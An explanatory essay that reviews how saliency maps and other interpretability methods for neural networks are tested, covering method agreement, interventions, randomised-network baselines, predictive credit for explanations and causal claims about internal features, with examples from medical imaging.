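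Maps also need to lead people to better ideas than they would have without them. Suppose engineers test ten possible shortcuts drawn from maps and ten suggested by colleagues who saw only the network's mistakes. If three from each group turn out to be real, the maps added nothing. Colin and colleagues' experiments come close to this comparison. Maps helped with the wolves but not with the foxes, so defenders of maps have to make their case separately for each kind of task.

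### Approximate explanations and the diabetes study

Oh's defence of approximate explanations as a route to scientific knowledge depends on distinguishing three functions. The true relationship in nature is f(X), the model's approximation of it is h\*(X), and the explanation's simpler approximation of the model is p\*(X). Oh is mainly interested in what p\* can teach scientists about f, whereas critics usually ask how well p\* matches h\*.

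The main example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. The best model's explanations pointed to nerve structures and to hormone-producing cells other than the insulin-making β-cells that doctors have long focused on. They also highlighted fat cells, so the researchers measured how far these were from the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes than in people without it.

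This was a good use of explanations, because the distance could have turned out to be the same in both groups. But as with the parcels and trays, the knowledge comes from the measurement, not the map. The finding about tissue could be true even if the map didn't faithfully reflect how the model worked, and a hospital would need to know whether it did before deciding to rely on the model.

Oh compares explanations to the idealised models that scientists routinely use. A physicist who ignores air resistance can estimate the error for a cannonball and explain why it will be much larger for a feather. Oh wants explanations to come with a similar conscious recognition of where they depart from the truth, but concedes that the proposal doesn't yet specify what limits would be sufficient or how to measure them. Oh also acknowledges relying on a single case study.

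Oh answers Ghassemi and colleagues' worry about confirmation bias by pointing out that human experts are prone to it too, and that nobody wants to abandon their judgement for that reason. This is a fair reply to anyone who would ban explanations, but it gives readers no reason to believe a particular map, and experts often earn trust through predictions that later events could have contradicted. Oh also suggests that even scientifically unsound model behaviour can advance understanding. Finding a flaw is useful, but if a sensible map and an absurd one both count as successes for the method, no result could refute the claim that the method works.

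### When several methods agree

Another way to support a reading is to compute maps with several methods and see whether they agree. The philosophers Schuster and Boge call such agreement explanatory robustness in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025). The idea goes back to the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". If methods with different faults give the same answer, those faults are unlikely to have caused it.

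Agreement between saliency maps is stronger evidence when the methods are independent. Suppose two methods each have a 0.9 chance of highlighting the edge of the lung if the network relies on it and a 0.6 chance if it doesn't. One map that highlights the edge should raise belief that the network relies on it from 0.50 to 0.60, and two independent ones should raise it to 0.69. But if the second method nearly repeats the first method's calculation, as SmoothGrad does with the plain gradient, belief should stay close to 0.60.

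Schuster and Boge recognise that all the methods may agree and still be wrong. They therefore require each method to be robust by itself first, meaning that it gives consistent explanations in related cases. They consider neither this consistency nor agreement between methods enough alone. This order is sensible, but a method can also be consistently wrong. Several programs that always highlighted the centre of the image would each be consistent and would agree with one another.

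There is evidence that some methods fail the individual robustness requirement. *The Dead Salmons* cites work by Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), who altered inputs so that the map changed arbitrarily while the network's output stayed the same. Leavitt and Morcos propose a related check, in which two networks with identical outputs across a dataset should get identical maps. This is too strict, because the networks could reach the same outputs in different ways. If every image of a collapsed lung in the dataset also shows a drain, one network could rely on the lung and the other on the drain and still give the same answers, and faithful maps of the two should differ.

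Agreement between methods adds the most evidence when they measure the same thing in very different ways, for example when masking patches and integrated gradients both identify the drain as important.

### What to blame when a test fails

Interventions produce stronger evidence than maps, but a single intervention rarely settles a question. Suppose an experimenter edits out the edge of the collapsed lung and the network's score stays the same. The map may have highlighted the wrong region, the reader may have misjudged what mattered in the right region, or the edit may have left enough of the edge for the network to detect. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the equipment and the surroundings, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them was false.

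A network may also have two routes to the same answer, each sufficient on its own. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons* analyses a tiny system in which two internal parts, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If the network for collapsed lungs used the lung's edge and the drain in this way, its scores would be as follows.

| Edge of collapsed lung visible | Drain visible | Score |
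|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High |
| Yes | No | High |
| No | Yes | High |
| No | No | Low |

An experimenter who starts with both the lung edge and the drain visible and edits out the drain sees no change, and may conclude that the network ignores drains. Editing out the lung edge instead would lead to the same mistake about the lung. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since "it uses the edge" and "it uses the drain" are equally simple and fit equally well. Adding a drain to an X-ray of a healthy chest would show that the network uses drains, because the score would jump from low to high. This is one reason to add a suspected shortcut to images without it, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their hospital tag, as well as removing it from images that have it.

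Suppose someone reads a saliency map as showing that a network relies on an edge. They could explain away any failed test by blaming the edit meant to remove that edge, but controls make this harder. Say the edit has a 0.7 chance of removing the edge. If the reading is true, the score falls whenever the edit works and otherwise stays the same. If the reading is false, the score has a 0.9 chance of staying the same. An unchanged score should then lower belief in the reading from 0.50 to 0.25. But the experimenter could first try the edit on a network known to rely on the edge. If that trial raises the chance that the edit works to 0.95, an unchanged score should lower belief from 0.50 to about 0.05. People can test each excuse, so they can use evidence to decide where to place the blame, though some uncertainty remains.

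### Explanations in words

Recent proposals try to make such tests part of the definition of an explanation. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, define an explanation as a description in ordinary language that predicts a model's output. A Grad-CAM map is only a measurement by this definition. They compare it to a 19th-century microscope image of a mitochondrion, which showed a striped, bean-shaped object inside a cell but not its role in producing energy.

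A good explanation should also be open to criticism, not depend on its proposer's authority, and be "hard to vary", meaning that changing its details would spoil its predictions. If a classifier seems to tell cows from camels but really tells meadows from deserts, replacing "meadow" with "aeroplane" in the explanation would ruin it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the same idea mathematically: an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity. This penalises excuses added after a failure, because each one adds complexity that a better fit to the data must offset.

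Schirris and colleagues tried their approach on a model that predicts the risk from colorectal cancer from tissue images. Its developers' analyses suggested that aggressive tumour growth and invasion of fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. Schirris and colleagues tested this by sliding a small window across the tissue so that a new feature gradually came into view. When healthy glands appeared, the score rose, although it should have fallen according to the explanation. It also rose when immune cells appeared, though many other areas with immune cells had low scores. Only the prediction about fat came true, and it did so consistently.

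Two of the three parts failed in the examples shown. Schirris and colleagues still describe the explanation as already predictive but incomplete, which is generous. The intervention was also imperfect, because a moving window loses tissue on one side as it gains tissue on the other. In the glands example, tissue that left the view might have caused the change.

They also measured how well whole explanations predicted the risk model's scores. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, an explanation and a description of each of 132 tissue patches, and asked it whether the risk model would score the patch high or low. The table shows the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

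| Explanation | All 132 patches | 29 patches with extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The absurd explanation did little better than guessing, and the reversed one did worse, so the method can distinguish bad explanations from better ones. But the detailed explanation did no better than one short sentence about tumour and immune cells. By Schirris and colleagues' standard, its details are easy to vary, at least in this test, since dropping them barely changed the score. They suggest that sorting scores into just high and low was too coarse to show the benefit of the details. They also note that GPT-4o is imperfect at reading medical images, so a low score may reflect its limits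 rather than a fault in the explanation.

### Comparing with networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many points in the scan without correcting for the number of tests, so some points passed by chance.

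To prevent similar errors, the paper treats an explanation as a statistical model that should answer a stated set of questions about the network. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, explanation e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. A question might be what the network would output if someone covered the bird's beak. If several explanations have the same lowest error, researchers should report all of them instead of choosing one.

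The paper also proposes a test against networks with random weights. Researchers choose a number that measures how well an explanation fits, compute it for the trained network, and repeat the whole analysis on B randomised networks:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

For instance, if covering the beak lowers the trained network's score for "bird" by 0.4, and none of 20 randomised networks shows as large a drop, then p = 1/21 = 0.048. If three do, p = 4/21 = 0.19, and the drop isn't good evidence that training made the beak important.

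The paper's experiments are about probes, simple classifiers used to extract information from a network's internal values. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Anyone who had compared the probes only with guessing would have credited the trained layers with a result that random layers could nearly match.

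For saliency maps, the choice of measure is critical. The paper suggests using the correlation between a map's scores and the real effects of interventions. But a method that masks one pixel at a time reports exactly those effects for single pixels, so its correlation is 1 on both a trained network and a random one. Comparing the two would give a p-value of 1 even though the maps are right about both networks, so the comparison would be a misleading test of whether a map is faithful. It makes more sense as a test of an interpretation such as "this network has learned to use beaks", which should not hold for a randomised network.

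### Credit for better forecasts

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, ask how much an explanation improves a forecast. They studied explanations that AI agents wrote for planned changes to machine-learning experiments, not saliency maps, but the design could work for both. A language model forecasts the result of each experiment from a description alone (D), from the description and its explanation (M), and from the description and an explanation of another case (S). If R is the average error, an explanation's credit is

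gain over the description = R_D − R_M

gain over another case's explanation = R_S − R_M.

The second comparison matters because any explanation might help a little, for instance by prompting a more careful forecast. The specific content of the right explanation seems to be useful only if that explanation helps more than the borrowed one.

Across 336 cases, Ning and colleagues could not confirm that the agents' explanations improved accuracy. In experiments on predicting whether chemicals are active in toxicity tests, the average error was 0.02056 with the description alone, 0.02041 with the right explanation and 0.02023 with the borrowed one. However, the typical difference between two forecasts of the same case fell by 64.5% with the right explanation and by 59.1% with the borrowed one. The explanations made the forecasts much more consistent but not noticeably more accurate. If human readers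 react the same way, seeing a map may make them agree more without improving their judgments.

The measure can detect a good explanation. In another experiment, the researchers wrote notes that revealed the true mechanism behind 40 tasks. The forecaster's average error fell from 6.39 percentage points with the description to 3.80 with the true note, but rose to 8.15 with a false one, so the forecaster didn't reliably reject bad explanations. The true notes gave a very strong clue, so the experiment doesn't show whether the measure would detect a slightly useful explanation.

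### Causal claims about a network's internals

Some researchers hope to avoid the problems of saliency maps by studying and changing the network's internal parts directly. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) think this work comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standards because researchers more often state what an intervention should do, but they argue that many of its claims still don't meet those standards.

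Explanations based on changing a network's internal features have three common failures. A change often affects several behaviours, not just the intended one. It may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several different features may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real cause. *The Dead Salmons* reports that some causal methods can produce explanations even for random networks.

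Many of Lee and colleagues' examples come from sparse autoencoders, which convert a network's internal values into a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. Researchers hope each feature stands for one concept. In one case, a feature identified in chat-formatted text seemed to represent refusing a request, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that none meets all three standards. Attention maps meet none, while concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on expert-labelled concepts, meet only falsifiability with certainty. These ratings are coarse, since a carefully worded claim based on an attention map can be tested. The argument also sometimes treats a claim that failed a test as unfalsifiable. When a refusal feature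 doesn't work on web text, the broad claim about it has been tested and refuted, whereas most readings of saliency maps can't be tested in this way.

Choosing between several possible causes is a more serious difficulty. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word might represent "doctor" or "male". Switching the neuron off changes the translation in either case, so this can't show whether the model infers gender from profession. A sentence about a male nurse could help distinguish the two possibilities, because the neuron should respond to it only if it represents "male".
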